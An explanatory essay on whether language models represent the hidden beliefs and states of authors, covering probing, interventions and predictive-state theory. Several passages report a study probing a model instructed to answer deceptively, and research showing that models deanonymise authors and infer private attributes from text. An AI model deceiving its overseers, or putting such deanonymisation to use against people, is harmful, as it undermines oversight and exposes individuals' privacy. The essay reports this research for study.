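# Can language models represent the hidden states of people and agents from text alone?

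## What is hidden, what is observed, and what "represent" means

A language model is a neural network that learns, from text alone, to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text. The people who wrote its training text had beliefs, goals and private information, which the text reflects only where they shaped the words. Researchers in machine learning and philosophy disagree about whether a model can learn to represent such states, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because they use "belief" and "represent" to mean different things.

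In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play a small version of poker with three players and a deck of twenty cards, numbered 1 to 20. Each player receives one private card, and after up to three rounds of betting the highest card among the remaining players wins the pot. In one of the prompts, the model plays as Player 1 and holds the 4. Player 0 opens with a bet of 15 chips, and Players 1 and 2 call. In the second round, Player 0 checks, Player 1 bets 5, Player 2 folds and Player 0 calls. Player 0 checks again in the third round, and the model has to choose its move.

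The text includes the rules, the bets and the 4, but not Player 0's card, which probably influenced the bets. A hidden state (also called a "latent state" or "latent variable" in many papers) is a variable that influences a text without appearing in it.

A reader can still learn something about the card. With the 4 out of the way, 19 cards remain, ten of them above 10, so the chance that Player 0 holds a high card starts at 10/19, or about 53%. Suppose, for illustration, that Player 0 opens with 15 chips 60% of the time on a card above 10 and 20% of the time on a lower one. After the opening bet the chance of a high card becomes

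$$\frac{10 \times 0.6}{10 \times 0.6 + 9 \times 0.2} \approx 77\%.$$

### Prediction, activations, probes and interventions

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. A token is a word or a fragment of one. In training, the network receives the start of an existing passage and outputs these probabilities. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody attaches labels such as "the writer doubted this" during this text-prediction stage. Commercial chatbots are trained further on ratings of their answers.

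The weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers that the network computes afresh for each text. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token starts out as a list of numbers, and each layer adds to that list, partly with information from earlier tokens. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and it is where they mostly look. (Engineers also call activations "hidden states", which is an unlucky overlap. The hidden state in the poker hand is the card, and it is nowhere inside the network.)

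A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a chosen variable from activations. In its simplest form it computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. For the poker game, Sobotka and colleagues collected 2,000 hands, recorded $h$ at the last token before the model's move, fitted the probe on hands where they knew the cards, and tested it on other hands. The prompt is not an input to the probe. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares the method to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

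An intervention goes further and changes the activations while the network is running. For example, one could push $h$ in the direction the probe associates with a high card for Player 0 and check whether the model bets more cautiously. A verbal report is simpler to get, because it only requires asking the model which card Player 0 probably holds.

### Three things called "belief"

Andreas gives an example in which a character called Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story describes Pat as never having seen the demonstration, a version of GPT-3 continues it by writing that Pat expects the ball to land first and that this is incorrect.

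Pat's expectation is an agent's belief: what a person, character or artificial agent takes to be true, whether or not it is.

An ideal reader who has seen only the opening of the story would give each of Pat's possible expectations a probability, just as the poker reader gave 77% to a high card. These probabilities form the posterior over hidden states, which many papers call a "belief state". The posterior depends on the text and the process that produced it, not on any language model. Sobotka and colleagues use a model's "internal beliefs" to mean something similar, the most accurate estimate of a hidden game variable that a linear probe can extract from the model's activations. They add that their definition does not assume the model uses the estimate.

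The remaining sense is the model's own commitment to a claim, for instance that the ball and the leaf fall at the same rate. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, or with a degree of confidence, and that helps to determine the output. They set four requirements, each a matter of degree:

- accuracy: the tags are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer;
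- coherence: they respect logic and survive rephrasing;
- uniformity: the same decoding method works across subjects;
- use: the tags play the role of beliefs in producing the output.

Andreas doubts that a language model as a whole has beliefs. If people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training corpus, there is no reason to expect the model to hold a belief about any given proposition. In this view, only the agents that it models in a particular context have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the question open because, although models are trained only to predict text, tracking the truth could help them do it.

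The senses are easy to confuse in practice. Tests of a model's own commitments need well-settled facts, and on those facts the true sentences are nearly the same as the ones most Westerners believe. A probe that seems to detect the model's commitments may therefore be detecting what most Westerners believe.

### Three ways of being hidden

Text implies some hidden states without stating them. Andreas discusses a model trained on product reviews without their star ratings. These reviews don't give the writer's verdict as a number, but a complaint about a torn seam would leave little doubt about it.

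Other states are private and leave occasional traces, like the poker card. The strength of a trace has a standard measure. If $z$ and $z'$ are two possible hidden states and $o$ is a new observation, the reader's log-odds between them should move by

$$\Lambda = \log \frac{P(o \mid z)}{P(o \mid z')},$$

where both probabilities also take account of everything that happened before. In another of the games that Sobotka and colleagues used, the opponent is one of two types. One type plays move A with probability 0.28 and the other with probability 0.63. A single A multiplies the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, which is weak evidence. Three in a row multiply them by more than 11.

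People and agents may also conceal their states deliberately. An employee who doubts a forecast may write to a client with complete confidence. In The Chameleon, a party game that Sobotka and colleagues also used, every player but one knows a secret word, and each gives a one-word clue. The player who doesn't know the word, called the chameleon, tries to pass as someone who does. In one sample game with the secret word "industrial revolution", a model playing the chameleon offered "Textiles" after the clues "Factory" and "Steam". A player who knew the word could easily have said the same. A good concealer picks words that are about equally likely under either state, which drives $\Lambda$ towards zero. The reader then has to rely on slips, or on knowledge of how concealers tend to behave.

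### A ladder of claims

The statement that a model "represents" a hidden state can stand for any of four claims, and each demands more of the network than the one before:

1. A probe can decode the state from the activations.
2. The probe does better than a comparable predictor that works from the raw text.
3. The decoded information affects the model's output.
4. The model can report the state when someone asks.

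Decoding is the easiest to establish and the easiest to overinterpret. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain why using the example of a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Suppose the network stores only the moves. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training, recover the moves from the activations, and compute the position on the board. The probe would be accurate even though the network did not represent the board. The usual precautions are to keep the probe simple and to give it a control task with random labels. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a score based on this control called selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

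A model's activations cannot hold more information about the hidden state than the text does, because the network computes them from the text and processing never adds information about the source. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the activations and the original sentence contain exactly the same amount of information about a linguistic property. Activations can therefore be better than raw text only in that the information is easier to extract from them. *Conditional Probing* (2021) measures how much a given family of probes can extract from the activations beyond what it extracts from a baseline.

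Sobotka and colleagues ran this kind of check on Llama 3.1 70B, in two-player games with two moves each. They trained a linear predictor directly on the payoffs and past moves. It estimated how often the opponent plays each move almost as well as the probe did, but this takes little more than counting. For the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium (the mix of moves from which neither player gains by departing), the predictor performed at chance and the probe well above it. Both depend nonlinearly on the observations, so the network must have done some of the computation. This is decent evidence for the second claim, though the check did not cover poker.

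None of it shows use. A network can compute a quantity and leave it idle, and *Amnesic Probing* (2020) makes the point bluntly: successful probing is no evidence either way about whether the model uses what the probe found. The remedy there is to delete the information and see what changes. If $w$ is the direction along which a probe separates two values of a variable, the edited activations are

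$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

which leaves that probe nothing to work with. Another method, activation patching, copies the relevant part of the activations from one input into the processing of another and checks whether the output follows.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the features a probe relies on can differ from those that influence a model's answers. The researchers took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and broke the model's activations down into thousands of features. Removing features that both weighed heavily in the probe and strongly influenced the answer flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped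 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's weights alone are not enough to distinguish the features that influence answers from those that matter only to the probe.

Interventions can also mislead. If deleting the information changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy, as Barez and colleagues note. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects, and found places where swapping activations flipped the count even though probes recovered little about the count there. The order of the ladder still holds, because a model cannot rely on a property that its activations do not encode, as *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out. But a failed probe at one spot is poor evidence that the information is absent.

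The third claim has only weak support in the strategic games. When Sobotka and colleagues shifted the activations towards a different opponent strategy, the model's play changed in the expected direction in around 70% of trials in the two-move games, where chance is 50%. In poker, one of the three models stayed at about chance.

Verbal reports were worse than probes in four of five tasks. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder readout than a trained probe. A correct report shows that the model can put the state into words, which a probe cannot show. But the question may itself trigger a new computation, so a correct report does not show that the answer came from the representation the probe found, or that the same information guides the model's play.

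Philosophers have proposed criteria for which of these claims deserve the word "represent". *Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out Harding's three: the activations carry information about something, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle be inaccurate. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches each criterion with an experiment. A successful probe supports the first, worse performance after deleting the information supports the second, and better performance after correcting the activations supports the third. *Representation in Large Language Models* drops the third criterion, partly on the ground that a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce success within a narrow domain.

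For hidden states, the criterion that a representation can be wrong is worth keeping, at least as a test. If Player 0 bluffs with a 3, a model that estimates cards from bets should encode a high card and play accordingly. This mistake would be better evidence of representation than many correct guesses, because a leak of the true card could not explain it. None of the criteria require verbal report, so a model could represent a card in Harding's sense without being able to name it.

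### The strong and the weak question

A language model cannot represent every hidden state behind a text, because some differences in hidden state have no effect on the text. Suppose that Player 0 bets in exactly the same way with a 12 as with a 13. Every betting history then has the same probability with either card, so no reader, human or machine, can tell the two cards apart from the betting, however many hands it sees (in statistical terms, the card is not identifiable). Likewise, no reader can detect a writer's doubt from the text if the doubt never changes a word.

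The weak form of the question covers only states that leave traces in text, and the answer could be yes or no. A player's card may shift the odds of each bet only slightly, so a network might predict bets fairly well from common betting patterns without estimating the card.

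## Why predicting text can require inferring its author's state

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make the best-known argument that a text predictor can never learn what an author has in mind. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. If $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ the set of communicative intents, meaning is a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$ that pairs each expression $e$ with the intents $i$ that people can use it to evoke. Understanding an utterance means recovering $i$ from $e$.

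A speaker's communicative intent, such as to get a window opened or to find out when somebody was born, is a hidden state. A training corpus contains expressions but never the intents behind them, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form does not get enough signal to learn the relation between the two.

In their illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands chat over an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and after enough listening it can predict how one castaway will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that castaway's place. It can manage small talk. But when the remaining castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus, which has never seen a coconut or a rope, can only reply with a stock compliment. She may well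 accept the reply, but she is the one making sense of it. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus fails because the answer depends on connecting the words to actual bears and sticks.

Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots do much better, but they learned from an enormous range of text and often images too, while the octopus had one couple's messages. The argument is supposed to hold for any amount of text, though, because people constantly form new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply.

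This assumes that a predictor without access to meaning can only memorise, but an objection that Bender and Koller discuss suggests another possibility. They imagined training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and then asking it to run a program. They argued that the code alone doesn't show what running it would do. Colleagues pointed out that shared code includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret tests. It isn't obvious why they would need to. If a test specifies that adding 2 and 3 gives 5, the 5 is one more token to predict, and a network that has learned what the function does will predict it better than one that hasn't.

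### Authors as hidden variables

Andreas makes the same kind of argument about authors. He uses the belief-desire-intention model, which comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs $B$, for instance a probability for each state the world might be in, and desires $D$, for instance a ranking of possible futures. From these it forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and the intention produces an utterance $U$. A corpus is the result of many different agents doing this. Summing over everything that the corpus leaves out gives the probability of an utterance:

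$$p(U) = \sum_{B,D,I} p(U \mid I)\; p(I \mid B, D)\; p(B, D).$$

A language model is a smoothed estimate of $p(U)$, and training never mentions the other three variables. They come back in as soon as the model has to continue a text that has already begun. Write $x$ for the text so far, $y$ for the next word and $z$ for the author's whole hidden state. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\; p(z \mid x).$$

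The last factor is the posterior over hidden states. If authors in different states would continue $x$ differently, the correct prediction depends on how probable each state is, given $x$. Andreas imagines a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Very few people believe that they are, so what most people think about vegetables is little help in predicting the continuation. The model has to estimate what else a person with this belief would say.

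He then makes two claims, which he labels C1 and C2. C1 is that current language models, when predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents mentioned in it. C2 is that these representations affect the model's predictions the way an agent's state affects what the agent says. On the ladder from the previous section, C1 requires at least successful decoding, and C2 requires evidence of use.

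"Language Models as Agent Models" (Andreas, 2022) claims only that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions. These qualifications matter because models also produce text that no coherent author would write. The paper opens with a passage by GPT-3 whose narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, and then remembers her mother always making it for her. Andreas also notes that his model of writing is simplified, since moods influence text as well, and some text comes from automated processes with no intention behind it.

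### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas built a toy encyclopedia of propositions, such as that cats are mammals, to test whether a network would learn about authors without being told about them. A-type authors believe the propositions in a set $\mathcal{A}$, B-type authors believe those in a different set $\mathcal{B}$, and O-type authors believe everything in both, even where the propositions contradict each other. Each type makes up a third of the authors. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions that the author believes.

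He generated 10,000 articles without author labels and trained an LSTM on them, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Of the articles the trained network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. A network that ignored authorship would have mixed the two sets in nearly every article.

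For C1, he trained a linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token, and it identified the author's type in 98% of new articles. For C2, he set the network's initial hidden representation to the average from A-type articles. The network then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly an ideal reader could identify the author. Suppose that $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ contain 100 propositions each and have none in common, and that authors pick at random, with repeats allowed. An A-type author writes any particular proposition from $\mathcal{A}$ with probability 1/100. For an O-type author, who has 200 to choose from, the probability is 1/200, and a B-type author never writes it. After $k$ propositions, all from $\mathcal{A}$,

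$$P(\text{A-type}) = \frac{(1/100)^k}{(1/100)^k + (1/200)^k} = \frac{2^k}{2^k + 1}.$$

| Article so far | A-type | B-type | O-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| one proposition from $\mathcal{A}$ | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| two from $\mathcal{A}$ | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| three from $\mathcal{A}$ | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| two from $\mathcal{A}$, then one from $\mathcal{B}$ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

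One proposition found only in $\mathcal{A}$ rules out a B-type author, but it takes several to make an O-type author unlikely, and more if the two sets overlap. If they had 50 propositions in common, one, two and three propositions found only in $\mathcal{A}$ would raise the probability of an A-type author to 60%, 69% and 77% respectively. A shared proposition on its own would leave A-type and B-type authors at 37.5% each.

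The author's type helps predict the next proposition. If the sets are separate, an ideal reader who has seen three propositions from $\mathcal{A}$ gives a 94% chance that the fourth will also come from $\mathcal{A}$. A reader who ignores the article so far would give 50%.

The same assumptions limit how accurate the probe can be. After five propositions, an ideal reader misjudges only the O-type articles whose propositions so far all come from the same set. These make up one in 16 O-type articles, or one in 48 articles overall, so the ideal reader is right about 98% of the time. Andreas measured this same accuracy, if each proposition counts as one token. If half of each set were shared, the limit would be only about 90%, so his sets probably overlapped very little. In that case, the activations contained practically everything that five propositions can reveal about the author's type.

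The results would be the same if every proposition were replaced with an arbitrary number, so the network doesn't need to represent what a cat is. The experiment therefore doesn't address the part of Bender and Koller's argument about the link between words and things. It does count against their further claim that reconstructing what lies behind a text from form alone is hopeless, at least for a state as simple as which list of sentences an author is willing to write.

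### Evidence from real authors

The closest real equivalent to the encyclopedia is a collection of product reviews, where each review has one author and the authors disagree. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, one byte at a time. A single unit tracked whether the review was positive or negative. They classified IMDB film reviews with 92.3% accuracy using only a threshold on this unit, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096 units, so this unit held nearly all the information about sentiment that the network retained.

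The researchers could also control the output by fixing the unit's value. When they held the unit at its positive value, the network wrote favorable reviews, and at the negative value it wrote complaints, though some complaints included a cheerful sentence or two.

This was a striking result in 2017, and it fits both C1 and C2. But sentiment is barely hidden in reviews. An older method based on counts of short word sequences, trained on labelled film reviews, reached 91.9% on the same test. The network had learned a useful summary of the visible words rather than something the reviewers kept to themselves. That summary was also suited to the product reviews it was learned from. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the network's full representation did slightly worse than a linear classifier based on word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggest this is because Yelp reviewers care about things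 like hospitality, which rarely come up in product reviews.

Inferring facts that authors never meant to reveal is a harder test. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and asked nine language models to guess eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status. In their best-known example, a commenter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that this person lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

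GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, with accuracy ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. After a commercial anonymisation tool deleted every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, down from 86%.

The labels are a weak point in this test. The researchers assigned them by reading the comments and kept the ones they felt quite certain about, so the accuracy measures agreement with careful human readers. If a man wrote like a woman, GPT-4 and the researchers could both have been wrong about him. The test also leaves out any attribute that no human reader could guess. In addition, guessing attributes may not require much of a model of the author. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) describes inferring sensitive traits from Reddit comments with relatively simple machine learning.

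Identity is a useful test case because researchers can check the answer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They had a language model summarise each user's posts, removed direct identifiers such as names and handles, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people and named the wrong person in 25 cases. This cost between one and four dollars per profile, which is alarming for privacy. But the agent relied partly on web search, so the result is weaker evidence of what a model can infer from text alone. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are also easier to find than most.

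In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no search or other tools, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's other writing. The largest test used 15,136 peer reviews from 2020 for ICML, a machine learning conference. Nobody had ever published these reviews or the names of their 3,342 writers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. It also found the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, but the rate differed widely between forums. It was 79% in one about the programming language C++ and 13% in one for questions about anthropology.

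A model can't have memorised the author of a review that was never online. It has to connect the review to other things the same person published, through habits of phrasing or recurring subjects and complaints. Having an AI rewrite the text only partly hid the author's identity, because clues in the content survived. The model seems to need exposure to the author's other writing. Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92% of stories by writers it reported knowing well, but under 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all.

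Desai and colleagues also asked whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas in a text, separately from who had written the sentences. One of their datasets contains stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. On a sample of these, Fable 5.2 attributed the sentences to a human every time and the ideas to an AI 98% of the time. So it could infer something about how a text was produced even when a person had chosen all the words.

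These inferences are impressive, but they support C1 only indirectly. The models inferred names rather than beliefs or goals, even if a name helps to predict both. The tests also relied on the models' verbal reports. Companies had trained these models further after the text-prediction stage, and the models could often reason before answering. On Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at low reasoning effort to 38% at maximum effort, so the question itself may have prompted much of the inference.

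Another approach is to train a language model on guesses at what a text's author thought but didn't write down. Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a web page as the compressed result of a longer thought process. A language model writes these guesses, and training uses them together with the original text. In mathematics, this worked better than training on the same amount of raw text. When a small model wrote the guesses for its own training, it kept improving over several rounds.

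This is good evidence that text is easier to learn from when the reasoning behind it is spelled out, but weak evidence that the guesses match what the authors were thinking, since the method doesn't check for that. For example, a mathematician may have found a proof by analogy with an older one, while the model generates a tidy derivation that explains the published steps just as well and may be better for training.

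### Predicting an author and imitating one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has argued that predicting text can require more ability than writing or imitating it. For example, a web page might list numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Its author picks 89 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8633, 89, 97". An imitator can do the same with any two primes. A predictor that has just read "8633" has to find the primes this author chose, which means factoring the number. If the primes had several hundred digits, a computer could still write the list easily, but no known method would let an ordinary computer predict the factors.

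The same goes for mistakes. A student who forgets to carry a digit makes the error without any effort. Someone who wants to predict the error has to know the right answer as well as this student's particular weakness. (The skill of chess players raises the same issue, and comes up again with the evidence from games.)

In the list of primes, the text completely determines the hidden state, since 8633 has only one prime factorisation, but the state is hard to compute. A hidden state can therefore be fully recoverable in principle and still be missing from the activations of every network trained so far.

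Yudkowsky's point is about perfect prediction, which no network achieves. Real networks have limited capacity, and training pushes them to use it where it improves predictions most. Factoring large numbers would help with only a handful of web pages. Some errors are random, and knowing the author better wouldn't help with those. The difficulty of the full task is therefore weak evidence about which parts of it a given network has learned. But it does remove one reason for scepticism, the idea that a predictor would never need to know more about authors than they know about themselves.

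### Back inference, and how much of it a network needs

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument from the author to the author's surroundings. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The camera stands for the whole process by which events in the world lead to web pages, which developers then collect, filter and cut into tokens. To predict the resulting text well, a model needs some account of the world that produced it.

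They picture this account as a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which variables depend on which others. Some of the variables are hidden aspects of the world that give rise to the visible text. A prompt fixes part of that text. The model then works back to the hidden states that most probably produced it, and uses them to predict what comes next. They call the first step "back inference".

Their examples show that the inference depends heavily on what the model already knows. Suppose the prompt is a report that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he wanted to be closer to his family. A model that knows he grew up there would infer another cause, perhaps an earthquake. In both cases, the user can condition the model only on a report of the move, not on the move itself, so the model has to account for the chance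 that the report is false.

On this view, a model that represented only the author would predict text badly, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent the author's immediate surroundings in some detail and more distant things in less detail, since each added detail improves predictions less than the last.

Hubinger and colleagues also published this part of the work on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website. A commenter there quoted the passages about hidden states and back inference, called the framing extremely strong, and didn't expect it to be true. Someone who appears to be a co-author replied that they don't expect a model to contain anything like a Bayesian network or to literally perform back inference. Both are ways of thinking about how a predictor might work. The commenter had already assumed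 this about the Bayesian network, but had been unsure how much the argument depended on back inference.

That answer is reasonable, but it makes the claim much weaker. If back inference describes only the results, then a good predictor behaves as though it had inferred the hidden states, but what happens inside it remains unknown. For the encyclopedia, a network with two switches may be enough. One switch turns on when a proposition from $\mathcal{A}$ appears, and the other when one from $\mathcal{B}$ appears. While only one switch is on, the network gives a 90% chance that the next proposition will come from the same set. Once both are on, it gives each set a 50% chance. The network makes these predictions without computing the probability that the author is A-type.

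Training penalises a network by $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that it gave to what actually came next. With separate sets, and compared with a network that always says 50%, these are the average savings when predicting which set comes next:

| Article so far | Ideal reader | Two switches |
|---|---|---|
| one proposition from $\mathcal{A}$ | 0.35 bits | 0.32 bits |
| three from $\mathcal{A}$ | 0.69 bits | 0.67 bits |
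| nine from $\mathcal{A}$ | 0.99 bits | 0.84 bits |

Early in an article, then, training does little to favor the full posterior over the switches. A probe for the author's type can't distinguish them either, because a reader who knows only which switches are on will guess the type correctly as often as the ideal reader does. The 98% accuracy that Andreas found is therefore compatible with both. A better test would be whether the activations track the probability of an A-type author as it rises from 67% after one proposition to 89% after three, while the switches stay the same.

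The argument from prediction applies only to hidden states that help a network predict text, and it doesn't establish which of those the network will learn. Sentiment affects words throughout a review, so tracking it improves many predictions. Tracking a private doubt that changes one word in a long report helps very little, and the author may be trying to reduce even that effect. If a doubt doesn't change the text at all, training doesn't favor representing it.

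## Which hidden states text can and cannot determine

Training favours representing a hidden state only if the text so far contains evidence about it, so that different texts should lead a reader to different odds. The text that follows must also depend on the state, even given everything written so far.

Either condition can fail alone. Suppose a machine has a hidden switch that is up or down with equal probability. It prints ten tosses of a fair coin and then the position of the switch. The switch never changes the coin's odds, so the ten tosses carry no evidence about it, although the eleventh symbol depends on nothing else. The best prediction for that symbol is 50% whatever the tosses were, and a network has nothing to track. (If the machine never prints the position, both conditions fail.)

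Now suppose the machine prints the position first and only tosses the coin from then on. Every reader knows the position from the start, but it doesn't affect any later symbol, so keeping it doesn't improve a network's predictions. A network might still keep it, and a probe might then find it.

A state can also meet both conditions and still not help a predictor, because the evidence may concern one part of the state and the consequences another. For example, an essay's slang may reveal the writer's age, while its next paragraph depends on the writer's politics. If age and politics are unrelated, knowing the writer's age doesn't help predict that paragraph.

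### The least a predictor has to remember

A more exact approach starts from the text and leaves hidden states out. Two past texts $x$ and $x'$ belong to the same predictive state if every possible future has the same probability after either of them:

$$P(\text{future} \mid x) = P(\text{future} \mid x') \quad \text{for every future}.$$

When the machine prints its switch position first, all pasts from then on belong to a single predictive state. In Andreas's toy encyclopedia with separate sets of propositions, the order of propositions doesn't matter, so articles that differ only in order share a predictive state. So do all articles of the same length that contain propositions from both sets, since only an O-type author could have written them.

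Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, call these classes causal states and prove that they are the minimal sufficient statistic for prediction. "Sufficient" means that the causal state predicts the future as well as the entire past does. "Minimal" means that one can compute the causal state from any other summary that predicts equally well.

Sufficiency follows from the definition, because a predictive state only merges pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. Minimality holds because a summary that merged pasts from two different predictive states would have to average their forecasts, and averaging different forecasts always adds uncertainty. For example, the next symbol might be a 1 with probability 90% after one past and 10% after another, with the two pasts equally common. A reader who can tell the pasts apart has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the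 symbol, while a reader who can't has to predict 50% and has 1 bit.

A rival that predicts perfectly therefore can't lump predictive states together, except for pasts that have zero probability. It can only split them more finely. If $S$ is the predictive state and $R$ is any equally good summary, then

$$H[R] \ge H[S],$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the summary.

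The theorem assumes a stationary process, one whose statistics don't change over time, while documents have beginnings and ends. It establishes which pasts a perfect predictor must be able to tell apart, but it doesn't limit how much extra detail a network can keep. A transformer has plenty of capacity for this because the activations for earlier tokens stay available as it processes later ones.

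### Does a perfect predictor need the full posterior?

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated poker hands. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, they make the stronger claim that to predict the next token in such a game, a model "must carry information at least as strong as" the posterior over hidden states.

Their supporting lemma extends the earlier formula for the next word, a weighted average over hidden states, to any future event $F$. Provided that the hidden state $z$ includes everything the future depends on,

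$$P(F \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, v_F(z),$$

where $v_F(z)$ is the probability of $F$ when the hidden state is $z$. The posterior is therefore enough for every prediction, but the lemma doesn't show that a predictor needs it. Two posteriors $b$ and $b'$ are interchangeable for prediction whenever

$$\sum_z \big(b(z) - b'(z)\big)\, v_F(z) = 0 \quad \text{for every } F.$$

In poker, if a hand ends because everyone else folds, the winner's card stays unseen. The bets indicated which cards were more likely, but once the dealer reshuffles, a reader can forget those odds and keep only what the bets suggested about how the winner plays.

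The claim can also fail because a predictor only has to predict one step ahead. Suppose there are three coins that land heads 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. One text establishes that the coin in use is the fair one, while another rules out the fair coin and leaves the other two equally likely. The two posteriors assign probability to different coins, but both give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. Their predictions differ only when they cover at least two tosses, since the chance of two heads in a row is 25% in the first case and 41% in the second.

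Shalizi and Crutchfield note that predictive states are optimal for predicting futures of all lengths, but that a simpler summary can predict equally well over a fixed horizon. Training scores a language model on one token at a time. When the next toss arrives, a transformer can attend to the earlier text and compute information it didn't need before, so it doesn't have to hold the full posterior in its activations at every position.

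The claim by Kamel and colleagues does hold for an ideal predictor of the whole future, if different posteriors that texts can produce always lead to different predictions. Each posterior is then a distinct predictive state. They call a belief over hidden hands the minimal predictive state in poker, which is right to the extent that every difference between hands eventually shows up in the bets or the revealed cards.

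### Tea on the left

So far the hidden process has been fixed and known to the ideal reader. A network trained on text isn't given the process, and very different processes can fit the same text. Two hidden processes are observationally equivalent if they produce exactly the same distribution of text. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that one can always add internal states to a process without changing what it produces. The fair coin with an idle switch is an example. More text can't distinguish equivalent processes, so a hidden state is identifiable only if it is the same in all of them, up to a stated ambiguity such as swapping labels.

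A description of someone's action may not determine their beliefs and desires, because different combinations of the two can lead to the same action. Someone who walks left may want tea and think it is on the left, or want to avoid tea and think it is on the right.

| | Thinks the tea is on the left | Thinks the tea is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Wants tea | walks left | walks right |
| Wants to avoid tea | walks right | walks left |

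If all four combinations are equally likely, seeing the person walk left rules out two of them. The reader now knows which desire goes with which belief, but the chance that the person wants tea is still 50%, as is the chance that they think it is on the left.

A prior would settle it. If 90% of people want tea, someone who walks left probably thinks the tea is there, again with a probability of 90%. But all of that confidence comes from the assumption about desire, and records of who walked where can't supply it. Let $r$ be the share of people who want tea and $q$ the share who think it is on the left, and suppose the two are independent. The share who walk left is

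$$rq + (1-r)(1-q),$$

which stays the same if $r$ becomes $1-r$ and $q$ becomes $1-q$. In a town where 90% want tea and 80% think it is on the left, 74% of people walk left. The figure is also 74% in a town where 10% want tea and 20% think it is on the left.

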